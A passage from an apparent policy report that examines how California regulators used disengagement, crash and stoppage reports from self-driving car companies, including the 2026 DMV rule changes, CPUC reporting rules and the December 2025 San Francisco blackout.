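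Finally, the company filing the reports largely controls the evidence, because it decides how to log events, which of them meet the definition and how to describe them. In *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 35% of the Cruise incidents in the federal crash reports were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise may have had worse crashes or filed fewer trivial ones, and the incident counts alone can't show which.

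Lin and colleagues see a dilemma, because the company that has the logs, mileage and context needed for a proper evaluation also has the strongest interest in the result. They want to keep company analyses, which are often the only ones possible, but make the methods open enough for others to repeat.

Waymo's crash data suggest that routine reports can show how safe a system is, up to a point. Waymo's own comparison found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and IIHS, working independently on an earlier and smaller set of miles, found 81% fewer. This agreement is good evidence that Waymo did not skew its analysis, but weaker evidence that the underlying data are accurate, because IIHS used Waymo's published mileage and crash reports that companies had filed themselves.

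### The evaluation contract

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written specification of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It would define the capability at issue, explain why the measured event represents it, and state the exposure and conditions to which the claim applies. It would also specify how events are logged and classified, who may see the data, what the system is compared with, and how independent the evaluators are. The parties would agree on the contract before the system goes into use, because unrecorded details of exposure and conditions may be impossible to recover later.

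For Nuro, such a contract might have covered the claim that the system needs less human help in ordinary city traffic than it did a year ago. The company would then have reported miles and disengagements separately for city streets, noted every change of vehicle and software, given its drivers the same instructions throughout and counted every takeover. An outside analyst would have had access to the logs. None of this is technically difficult for a company that records its cars' every movement, and it would have made the tripled rate much more informative.

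The proposal is sensible, and most useful when a regulator is drafting the conditions of a trial, but it is incomplete. Lin and colleagues present it as a concept, with no worked example, and leave open how well it would transfer from driving to other fields. They set no numbers, so two parties could sign a contract that was clear on every point and still collect 250 cases to support a claim that needs 30,000. They also don't say what happens when a company departs from the terms. Finally, a valid comparison needs stable conditions, but companies run trials largely to change their systems. They could address this by repeating part of their testing under fixed conditions, though they would have to pay for miles from which their engineers learned little.

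The contract also addresses comparative claims in particular. Lin and colleagues agree that data too weak for those claims remain valuable for detecting failures.

### How many miles would prove safety?

Even perfectly comparable reports are limited by how rare the worst events are. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, crashes in the US killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and police and other records showed 77 injuries and 190 crashes over the same distance.

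| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

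The top row again uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The distances in the bottom row depend heavily on how much safer the cars are. If the cars cut deaths by 5% instead of 20%, the 11 billion miles becomes 215 billion.

When Kalra and Paddock did their analysis, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode since 2009. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

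Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. It must have passed 275 million within weeks. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 17 months, compared with RAND's 12.5 years.

Waymo has not necessarily met the test for deaths, because that test assumes nobody dies. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. At the current pace, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles. The evidence on less severe harm is already strong. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, and a gap that wide can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20% improvement. Results for individual cities can still be uncertain. IIHS found Waymo's overall crash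 rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

The 2016 estimate still applies to newcomers. Nuro's 157,561 miles in 2025 are about a tenth of the crash-free distance needed for even the least demanding figure in the table. Waymo drove most of its miles carrying passengers after regulators had allowed it to operate, so the strongest evidence came after the decision it would ideally have informed. Kalra and Paddock expected something like this and recommended pilot studies as an intermediate step, along with rules designed to change as evidence came in, for instance through scheduled safety reviews.

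### What routine reports do well

The most dependable use of routine reports is to supply the number of miles driven, the denominator needed to calculate rates. IIHS lacked that figure for every company but Waymo. Mileage also leaves less room for interpretation than disengagements, because someone has to judge whether a disengagement was necessary.

Reports can also show a trend, provided that the operation stays much the same. Hong and colleagues built a statistical model to look for trends in the California records of four fleets from December 2017 to November 2019. The model treats the expected number of disengagements on any day as the miles driven multiplied by an underlying rate, which can change over time. If the rate falls, the fleet needs less human help per mile. The model was possible because companies began giving the exact dates of disengagements in December 2017, having previously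 filed only monthly totals. Companies still reported mileage by the month, so the researchers had to assume that each car drove the same distance every day and could not have linked a day with many disengagements to heavy traffic.

A trend gets harder to see as a system improves. Zoox's 20 disengagements in 2025 could have been 12 or 30 by chance. If it drove the same distance the next year, its count would have to fall to 9 or fewer before a regulator could be confident of an improvement. A company with thousands of disengagements could demonstrate an improvement as small as 10%. A regulator therefore learns less each year from an improving system's reports, unless it switches to counting a more common event.

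A regulator needs only one example to learn that a kind of failure exists. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one instance of anything that happens once in 1,000. The report has to leave room for a written description, because a fixed list of categories can capture only what its designers thought of. In the federal crash reports, IIHS's researchers found cars that had scraped their undercarriage turning into a car park or been struck by the arm of a parking gate. These incidents mattered little for safety, but a dangerous and unfamiliar failure would also appear in a company's written account. The three researchers went through the accounts of 977 incidents themselves, and they consider that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

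## What did California learn from disengagement reports?

California required disengagement reports from self-driving companies for more than a decade. It abolished them in April 2026, saying it had learned little about safety from them. The state legislature had allowed testing on public roads with a driver in 2012, and the DMV issued its first testing rules in 2014. Rules that took effect in April 2018 added a permit for testing without a driver and a deployment permit, which allowed a company to put its vehicles into ordinary use and charge passengers for rides.

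Companies with a testing permit reported each year how many miles their vehicles had driven themselves, and when and why self-driving mode had ended. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, switching off self-driving mode legally counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a vehicle without a driver, it counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

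Under this definition, a driver's takeover had to be reported if the car was about to run a red light, but not if the driver wanted to park for lunch. The DMV later described the rule quite differently when it justified the repeal.

The last reports under this system covered the year to 30 November 2025. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles, 4.192 million of them with no driver on board. The DMV published the figures on 20 February 2026, so a takeover on the first day of the reporting year became public almost 15 months later. By then, a company that updated its software every month would have released more than a dozen newer versions.

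The definition of a disengagement also fitted driverless cars badly. With no driver to take over, a disengagement had to mean that something else switched the system off. A driverless car that stopped in the middle of a junction and stayed there with its system running had arguably not disengaged.

### The driving that the reports left out

Companies did not have to report disengagements for driving under a deployment permit. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists further exclusions: private roads, testing in other states, simulation, and systems too limited to count as self-driving.

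The deployment exemption mattered most because it covered most of Waymo's driving. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. That is an average of about 22 million miles a year. In its last disengagement report, Waymo declared about 3.3 million test miles, or roughly 15% of that average. The true share for that year was probably lower, because the service was growing quickly.

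The exemption had some logic. The 2018 rules treated testing as the uncertain stage, and a company applying for a deployment permit had to certify that its vehicles could obey all the rules of the road. A takeover count also means little when nobody is in the driver's seat. But the DMV did not replace the count with another measure, so routine reporting to the state stopped as a system moved from testing into service and its mileage multiplied.

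The exemption also made the remaining data unrepresentative. Waymo's 174 disengagements in the last reporting year came from whatever it was still testing, perhaps new vehicles or new areas, and not from its established service. Waymo's yearly rate was a poor measure of its progress because it covered only an unusual and shrinking part of the company's driving.

### What the DMV did with the reports

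The Assembly's paper counts only two DMV actions against manufacturers since the agency first authorised self-driving vehicles, one against Pony.ai and one against Cruise, both after collisions.

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA found that the self-driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Small rounding differences could make a diagnostic check wrongly report that the car had lost track of its position. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. The DMV reinstated the permit by late 2022, but required a safety driver.

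Disengagement reports might have caught this sort of fault. If the same error had earlier shut the system down on a quiet road without causing a crash, Pony.ai would have had to list it, and an official who read the entry could have asked why a car with no real fault had switched itself off. The Assembly's account mentions no earlier shutdown, so it is unclear whether there was any warning. A yearly report would also have helped only if the fault had appeared well before the filing date.

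According to the same account, Pony.ai was later suspended, apparently over safety violations by its test drivers. The disengagement reports would not have helped either, because they described how the vehicles performed and did not include driving records.

Cruise's problems became public in August 2023, days after another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock. Its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began, and Cruise never got them back.

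This record is thin partly because the 2018 rules let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit but take no milder action. A worrying rise in a company's disengagements would rarely have justified either, so even DMV staff who read the reports carefully might have done little with the figure beyond calling the company. The 2026 rules added the smaller restrictions on fleet size, area and hours described earlier, which the DMV could use to respond to a monthly figure.

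The larger failure was that the reports did not cover driverless cars getting stuck in traffic. This happened often enough for San Francisco's transport authority to complain in January 2023, citing emergency calls about stops that lasted from minutes to hours. The DMV was receiving a detailed account of every reportable takeover during testing, but according to the California State Assembly, it knew of these incidents only from social media and news reports.

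Testing data do seem to have shaped one rule. The 2026 rules require a company to test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver before it can apply to test without one. The California DMV states in its Final Statement of Reasons that it based this figure on testing data from manufacturers that already had driverless permits. That meets this report's standard for regulatory learning, although the data may have come from permit applications rather than the yearly reports.

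The lesson is modest, though, because the threshold reflects how far companies had driven before the DMV was satisfied, not how much driving it takes to show that a car is safe. The RAND calculation described earlier would require about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, about 32 times the threshold, to show that a car crashes no more often than a human. The DMV accepts that mileage alone cannot show that a car is safe, particularly when it comes to rare events, and says it will consider the miles alongside the company's wider safety argument.

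### What researchers got from the same data

Researchers outside the DMV had some success with the filings. Hong and colleagues used them to build the trend model described earlier, which showed that the data could support a proper statistical analysis of reliability over time. But the model could not show whether fewer disengagements meant fewer crashes, which was what the DMV most needed to know.

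The mileage figures were probably more useful than the disengagement counts, because *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used them as the denominator of its incident rate, which fell.

Crash reports revealed a pattern that disengagement reports were poorly suited to detect. The California State Assembly cites a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* that found 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. A car can cause such a crash by braking sharply for no good reason while staying in self-driving mode. If the driver doesn't intervene, there is no disengagement to report.

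NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard inappropriately and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. The agency closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall. The DMV's new rules include a report on hard braking. A regulator could have asked for one years earlier if it had compared the crash reports with the disengagement reports and noticed what was missing from the disengagement reports.

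### Why the DMV abolished the reports

In April 2025 the DMV formally proposed making disengagement reports monthly, and companies objected. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, told the DMV that monthly reports would be burdensome in early testing and suggested quarterly ones. Nuro argued that disengagements were an unreliable measure of safety, and that reporting those unrelated to safety would overwhelm companies and the DMV with data of little value. Several others made similar complaints. While revising the proposal, the DMV dropped disengagement reports altogether.

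In a short explanation in its Final Statement of Reasons, the California DMV accepted the companies' argument that disengagements are often routine and concluded that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

The DMV's argument for repeal relies on what companies said. The passage cites no analysis of the filings, although the DMV held more than a decade of them, along with crash reports from the same companies. It could have checked whether companies with rising disengagement rates went on to have more crashes, or whether the listed causes had pointed to later recalls. Finding no such links would have been a strong argument for repeal, and useful to any other regulator thinking of asking for the same data.

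The DMV also appears to have misdescribed the old rule. In its answer to the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, it wrote that the rule required reports of "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But the legal definition covered only failures of the technology and cases where safety required the system to be switched off, so routine interventions were never reportable.

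One possible explanation for the mismatch is that companies were objecting to the 2025 proposal. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, called the proposed definitions of disengagement overly broad, and Nuro complained about including events unrelated to safety. Both comments suggest that the draft would have widened the definition. If so, the DMV applied a fair criticism of its new draft to the old rule.

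Another is that companies' reporting no longer matched the written definition. Companies differed in what they counted, which a later section examines, and some may have reported routine takeovers to be safe. That would be a reason to enforce the definition or clarify it.

The DMV's case is strongest on precautionary takeovers. A test driver who sees a cyclist wobble has about a second to decide whether to trust the car, and good drivers will often take over when the car would have coped. Whether safety "required" the takeover is then a matter of opinion, and a cautious company will look worse than a careless one. This is a real defect, but in simulations cited by Bloomfield and colleagues, about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. That suggests these takeovers contained a good deal of information about safety, though a regulator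 would have had to ask which takeovers those were.

### What the new system failure report leaves out

For testing with a driver, the DMV replaced disengagement reports with reports of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its share of the driving, even if it only degrades the system's performance. A company reports it only if the test driver took over in response.

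The new rule differs from the old one when a driver takes over although nothing is broken. Suppose a car's sensors and software are working as designed, but the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the driver brakes to avoid a collision. Under the old rule this was plainly a disengagement, because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a misjudgement is a malfunction. If it decides the system worked normally but made a mistake, the event goes unreported. Such mistakes may well matter more to a regulator than a failed sensor, because the car gives no sign that anything is wrong.

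The DMV seems to expect companies to read "system failure" fairly broadly, since the causes they can choose from include weather, construction and other road users' actions, as well as hardware and software faults. But Los Angeles's transport department still asked what the term meant, and companies pressed for a narrower definition. Waymo wanted to report only failures likely to end a trip immediately, and Nuro wanted to leave out planned disengagements and test scenarios.

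The DMV refused both requests. It told Waymo that a narrower rule would miss failures that call for human help without ending the trip. It told Nuro that limiting reports to "unexpected" failures would create subjective distinctions between manufacturers. The second reply is sensible, but the DMV's own test has the same problem, because companies may also differ on whether a takeover was a response to a failure.

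The rule also requires a description of the underlying cause in plain language, but the Final Statement of Reasons is inconsistent on this point. The DMV refused Zoox's request to drop the descriptions, saying they support transparency. Yet it assured the industry association that companies could pick from the list of causes instead of writing a free-form account. If companies only pick from the list, the DMV will receive data that are easier to count but lose the written accounts in which an unfamiliar kind of failure is most likely to show up.

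### The other new reports

System failures are one of four regular reports under the 2026 rules. Crash reports continue separately, in the format that the federal government uses.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in self-driving mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, for systems that rely on a human to take over |
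| Immobilisations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |

The biggest improvement, in the last column, is that the DMV's routine reports cover commercial service for the first time, including the miles that Waymo drives with passengers. San Francisco had asked for this and for mileage by county and large city. The DMV declined the second request because it thought this would burden companies and produce inconsistent data, though it can still request a breakdown. The lack of routine local figures is a considerable loss, because location alone can change a crash rate severalfold, as in the earlier comparison of Phoenix and San Francisco. A statewide total can't show whether a fleet is getting better or moving to easier roads.

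An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Companies must report the location, the speed limit, how many minutes the vehicle stood there and what they tried before a human moved it. They must also state whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was one of several of the company's vehicles stuck at once. City officials had been trying to piece together these details from emergency calls. However, the definition does not seem to cover a car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives off by itself, which could exclude many of the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025.

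### Hard braking and what companies had removed

To be reportable under the thresholds given earlier, a braking event must slow the car by at least 3 metres per second, roughly the difference between 40 and 33 miles per hour. A car that brakes at just over 5 metres per second squared has to do so for about 0.6 seconds to qualify, because in half a second it loses only about 2.5 metres per second.

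The DMV's replies to comments describe the braking rule differently from the adopted text. The DMV told San Francisco's transport authority that the rule covered braking above 0.5g with a loss of at least 7 miles per hour within one second. Its reply to the carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, seemed to say that either the hard deceleration or the drop in speed was enough. The first version is close to the adopted rule, but the second would include any gentle slowdown of 3 metres per second. The adopted text binds companies, so the confusion should matter less once they use the DMV's templates, but counts of braking events are useful only if everyone agrees on what to count.

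San Francisco and Los Angeles both asked the DMV to drop the 35-mile-an-hour condition, which exempts streets with lower limits. San Francisco's transport authority argued that hard-braking data help identify the streets where people get badly hurt. In that city, 12% of streets account for more than 68% of severe and fatal injury crashes. The DMV replied that severe braking predicts crashes better at higher speeds, citing unnamed research, and that low-speed events would add a lot of data with little predictive value. That may be true of crashes in general, but it is less persuasive for a robotaxi service in a dense city, where much of the risk to pedestrians is on slow streets.

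The DMV made the most significant cut at the industry's request. The proposal had required companies to describe everything that contributed to each braking event, and what they had done to fix the cause. Companies objected that this would need staff to review every event by hand, and the DMV removed it. Instead, they report details that a computer can fill in, namely the type of object the driving system recognised and braked for, how far away it was, how fast the car was closing on it, and how hard the car braked.

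Deleting the description saves labour but also loses information. The object field records what the car's software detected, so if a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the entry will read "pedestrian", the same as for a real one. The DMV will not be able to tell an emergency stop that saved someone from a mistake that nearly caused a rear-end crash. A company would have had to admit to the mistake in the deleted description. The DMV can still ask about individual events, but it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

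Companies did not get everything they asked for. Zoox and the industry association wanted no braking reports. The association also wanted quarterly reports during testing and no filings for months with nothing to report. The DMV kept the empty filings, and it kept monthly reports because testing is the stage with the most variable and least proven technology. It estimated that the whole package, not only the reports, would cost industry about $5.8 million in the first year and $6.8 million a year after that. Waymo expected to spend millions of dollars over two years, mainly on reporting.

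### Who can see the new reports

Outside researchers could use the old disengagement reports because they were public, but the new reports may not be. San Francisco asked the California DMV to keep making data on individual events available for independent research. The DMV replied that it may publish aggregate data, but that releasing the raw reports could expose trade secrets, sensitive safety information or personal data. It gave similar answers to other cities and to a trade union.

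Some of the DMV's replies were more generous. It told Los Angeles that it would share non-confidential data and, where feasible, let users filter data by city or county. How much it shares will depend largely on how much companies mark as confidential and how closely the DMV checks those claims. Waymo has already asked it to keep braking data confidential, to avoid misinterpretation.

Aggregate totals would rule out work like Hong and colleagues', which depended on knowing which car failed and when. There is a fair argument for caution about releasing event data, since the public and the press often misread disengagement figures as a ranking. But if the DMV withholds the data, it will need to do that analysis itself, and its record with the old reports gives little reason to assume that it will.

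There is little data to judge the new rules by so far. The DMV announced them on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later, and gave companies 120 days from the effective date to prepare for monthly reporting. If that period began with the announcement, it ended on 26 August, and the first monthly reports would have been due in September at the earliest. The first report on commercial services was due after the first full calendar quarter, which on the same assumption ended on 30 September. By December 2026 the DMV could have had a few months of test data and one quarter of figures from Waymo's passenger service. That is enough to prompt questions about a cluster of failures or a junction where cars keep getting stuck, but too little to establish a trend for most companies.

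## Did trip and stoppage reports from robotaxis serve regulators better?

A company that wants to carry passengers in self-driving cars in California needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as one from the DMV. The CPUC regulates companies that drive people for hire and focuses on the safety and fair treatment of passengers. It created pilot permits for free rides in 2018 and deployment permits for paid rides in 2020, and both come in versions with and without a safety driver. Holders of either permit have to report every quarter, so the CPUC received regular data on paid robotaxi service during the years when the DMV's disengagement reports left it out.

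### What the early reports hid

The pilot permit required companies to file totals for miles driven, waiting times, the number of people in each car and rides in wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Companies in paid service had to file a row for every trip request, including those that no car fulfilled, with its time, place, distance and vehicle.

Paid services reported incidents separately, as quarterly totals. A company might report 12 collisions and 40 complaints alongside hundreds of thousands of trips. The CPUC could calculate rates per trip, but could not see whether the complaints were concentrated on one street or on Saturday nights. It did receive collision counts by census tract, a small area used in population counts.

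In its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024), the California Public Utilities Commission acknowledged these faults. It wrote that quarterly totals allowed no analysis of trends beyond broad counts, and that details of complaints and traffic citations might give early warning of more serious problems. Staff could already ask a company for details, but the commission considered such requests less efficient and less open to the public than regular reports. It also found that the pilot reports had contained too little information to help staff investigate and evaluate the pilots.

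The most serious gap concerned stoppages, when a driverless car stays still in traffic although it should be moving. Neither permit required details of them. When the CPUC proposed new rules in May 2023, it cited concerns about cars that had blocked traffic, trams and emergency crews. It could not have learned of the problem from its own reports, because they had no place to record it.

### The 2024 rules

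Since 2025 companies have listed each incident separately, with its time, coordinates and vehicle. They must also send the CPUC unredacted copies of the crash reports they file with the federal government, so the CPUC can read the narratives that are blacked out for outside researchers.

The CPUC counts a stoppage when a car has stopped, cannot proceed without outside help, and has stayed stopped for long enough. Outside help includes advice from a remote worker as well as a visit from a recovery crew. The stoppage runs from when the car stops, even if it stopped for a routine reason, until it moves again.

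The company must file a separate entry for each stop of two minutes or more. The entry records the time and place, whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a tram or an emergency crew, whether a passenger was aboard, and how the stop ended. If staff had to attend, it also records when they set out and arrived. For stops of 30 seconds or more, the company reports monthly figures for the whole fleet, including the average and median time to resolve them and the share that required someone to remove the car.

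Pilot companies have to file the full set of reports in any quarter when they provide more than 300 passenger trips. Smaller pilots still file totals, and a company with no trips reports that it had none.

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox had wanted to report much less, only stoppages where staff had to retrieve the car in person, since a car may stop safely for many reasons. They opposed fuller pilot reports as a burden on young companies, and Cruise said monthly filing would require extra staff. Waymo and the industry association feared that the public would misread figures on routine stops. The companies also questioned why the CPUC needed data more often, and whether its staff could analyse it.

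San Francisco wanted much more, including monthly reports, a retroactive list of every unplanned stop by a driverless car, and a link between each citation and the trip on which it occurred. It also saw value in reporting every call a car made for remote assistance, even if many were harmless.

The CPUC chose quarterly reports and kept the broad definition of help. It declined to link incidents to trips, though an analyst could probably match many of them by vehicle and time. It called the worry that the data would be misread premature, because it could decide later what to publish. The companies' best objection concerned how the data would be analyzed, and the decision answered it only partly. The CPUC said it would follow up on individual stops and watch trends, but it set no level of stoppages that would lead it to act.

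The rules also took more than two years from their proposal to produce usable data. For the first quarter of 2025, companies in paid service reported every stop of at least two minutes, whether or not the car had needed help. The full definition of a stoppage applied from April, so the first complete reports were due on 1 August 2025. Any fall in reported stoppages between the first and second quarters would partly reflect the change in definition.

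### What the CPUC has done with the reports

The CPUC's clearest use of the reports has been to track growth. Before December 2022, driverless passenger service averaged under 10,000 miles a quarter. It passed 138,000 miles in the quarter that began that month, 672,000 in the summer of 2023 and 2 million in the spring of 2024. The commission cited this growth as a reason for closer oversight, so the reports did teach it something. The case for listing every stoppage would have been much weaker at 10,000 miles a quarter.

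The CPUC also made a smaller use of the reports, to see how many companies its 300-trip threshold would affect. The reports for March to May 2024 showed that two of the four active pilots exceeded 300 trips. The number itself was a judgement that about 100 trips a month counts as small-scale testing. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 300 miles, and the CPUC changed it after companies objected.

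The CPUC had planned a more ambitious use of the companies' data. In its 2020 decision on paid service, it promised a later rulemaking to evaluate the data and revise its rules. It opened that rulemaking in August 2025. The draft order, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules*, mentions the promise but cites no figures from the quarterly reports in its questions. The questions draw on other sources, such as news stories about parents who sent children alone in robotaxis and companies' announcements of partnerships. Staff had also compared two versions of Waymo's passenger safety plan and found only small changes, which led them to ask whether every expansion needed a new plan.

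The first proposed decision from that rulemaking is similar. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed on 4 September, would let staff approve certain exemptions from the rules for hired vehicles without a commissioners' vote. The justification is that, in staff's experience, nobody had contested such exemptions and the CPUC had observed no safety issues related to them. None of the nine findings of fact cites a reported figure. Commissioners could vote on the proposal from 8 October, and it is unclear whether they have adopted it.

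This is less damning than it sounds, because most of the issues were administrative, and a regulator does not need a crash rate to decide how often a company should renew an exemption. The CPUC left the harder question of children travelling alone for a later decision. But the proposal also covered vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, and the CPUC put off larger changes to those rules partly because it had little data on how such vehicles worked in practice. Zoox had already carried passengers in them under a pilot permit, so good pilot reports should eventually help provide that data.

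### The blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. these requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

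Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's two-minute definition. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others retrieved it after the others.

The city searched its own records for the same day and found 42 separate incidents, according to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), which also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments.

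| | Waymo's figures | The city's records |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Noon to 11 p.m. | 2 p.m. to midnight |
| What they count | Stops of two minutes or more in which the car needed help | Incidents at a known place, from emergency and information calls, fire chiefs and transit staff |
| Total | 1,593 | 42 |
| Normal day | Not given | 6 on the previous Saturday |
| Cars that emergency crews moved | 2 cases known to Waymo | At least 4 incidents |
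| Known effects | Contributed to congestion | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes; 7 incidents of blocked public transport |

The city could never have reached the larger number because its systems exist to send out ambulances and run buses, and staff had little time that evening to record the location of every stuck car. The agency warned that its count was too low.

The larger number is still a poor measure of disruption. Waymo pointed out that it included cars delayed by congestion or other drivers, and that nobody could be sure a car had needed help without reviewing each stop. It works out to nearly two stops per car, but Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual that was. The city's smaller count is better in this respect because it shows a sevenfold rise from the week before.

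The city's records also show that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, spending more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold. One caller spent 53 minutes on the line. The CPUC's stoppage report has no field for the time spent on these calls, although it does require companies to state whether a car blocked an emergency crew. Waymo knew of fewer cars moved by emergency crews than the city did, which suggests that a company's answers to such questions will be incomplete. A regulator would need both the city's and the companies' records, matched by time and place.

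### How the number came out

The figure became public because the administrative law judge running the CPUC's rulemaking asked for it. On 6 January 2026, prompted by reports of cars stopped in traffic, the judge sent the companies questions about the blackout. Waymo had already given CPUC and DMV staff some preliminary information in confidence.

At a hearing three days later, Waymo's lawyer said the company did not yet have the number of stoppages, and that the number would be confidential anyway. According to the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), the judge asked whether even a bare total, such as 75 vehicles, would be a trade secret. The lawyer said yes, arguing that anyone who compared the total with a map of the dark traffic lights could work out how heavily Waymo was using its fleet. The judge replied that the commission had not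 yet ruled on such claims.

Waymo disclosed the total in a written answer on 30 January. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it was not giving up any of its claims over its quarterly reports.

The routine report covering December was due on 1 February, two days later, so the CPUC should have received details of the same stops anyway, each with its own time and coordinates. The judge's request made those details public. Without it, they would have gone to the CPUC under a claim of confidentiality, and the city would probably still have had only its 42 incidents.

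The routine reports still helped, because Waymo had been applying the CPUC's definition of a stoppage to its logs for months and used that definition in its answer. Before 2025, the same question might have started an argument about what counted as a stop.

The quarterly reports were too slow to help during the emergency. A report due six weeks after a blackout cannot help anyone clear a junction, and a blackout on 1 October would not have appeared in the routine reports for four months. Speed matters less when the city is writing rules and emergency plans, but it still needs the details.

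### Trade secrets on public roads

No company had claimed confidentiality for the old pilot reports, so the CPUC published them in full. Cruise and Waymo claimed it for parts of their reports on paid service, including those on trips, incidents and complaints. Public access therefore narrowed when companies began carrying paying passengers.

In its 2024 decision, the California Public Utilities Commission put off ruling on the claims because companies had not yet had a chance to make their case about the new kinds of data. San Francisco had asked it to decide in advance which kinds would be public. The question was still open at the January hearing, more than a year later. Waymo then argued against settling it for the whole industry and said that any such ruling should apply only to future reports.

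Waymo's argument has some force for a continuing series of reports, because a competitor that saw the time and place of every stop for a year could learn a good deal about where and when the fleet was busy. The argument is much weaker for a single day's total. Waymo later published the number of cars in the area, which reveals more about the use of its fleet than the number of stops does.

Secrecy makes it harder for the city to plan. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency estimated that up to 64 stops had required someone to retrieve the car, but it did not know where those cars had stopped, for how long, or whether they were near fire stations or tram lines. It wanted those facts to plan for an earthquake, when a larger fleet might face a longer blackout. It asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims over stoppages as soon as possible, and warned of a repeat of the ride-hailing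 industry's disputes over data, which had lasted more than a decade.

A sensible compromise would be to share locations and durations with emergency planners and publish totals by district. The 2024 decision leaves this option open, since the CPUC said it would consider how much to publish and in what form.

### What followed

Waymo changed its system so that a sudden rise in requests for help with dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which makes the cars there ask for help less often. These requests resemble the data San Francisco had wanted companies to report in 2023. A routine count of them might have exposed the weakness earlier, since Waymo's lawyer said the cars had relied on the same kind of requests in smaller outages. But those outages may have looked like successes in the data too.

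The CPUC's response was limited. Waymo had applied on 28 January to extend its paid service to more of northern and southern California and to use a new vehicle. San Diego's transit system objected, citing the blackout as evidence that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and its messages to riders. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026), which does not mention the quarterly reports.

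The blackout appears to have led staff to ask for something new in May, which is a form of regulatory learning. But news coverage and the city's complaints could have prompted the same request without any routine report.

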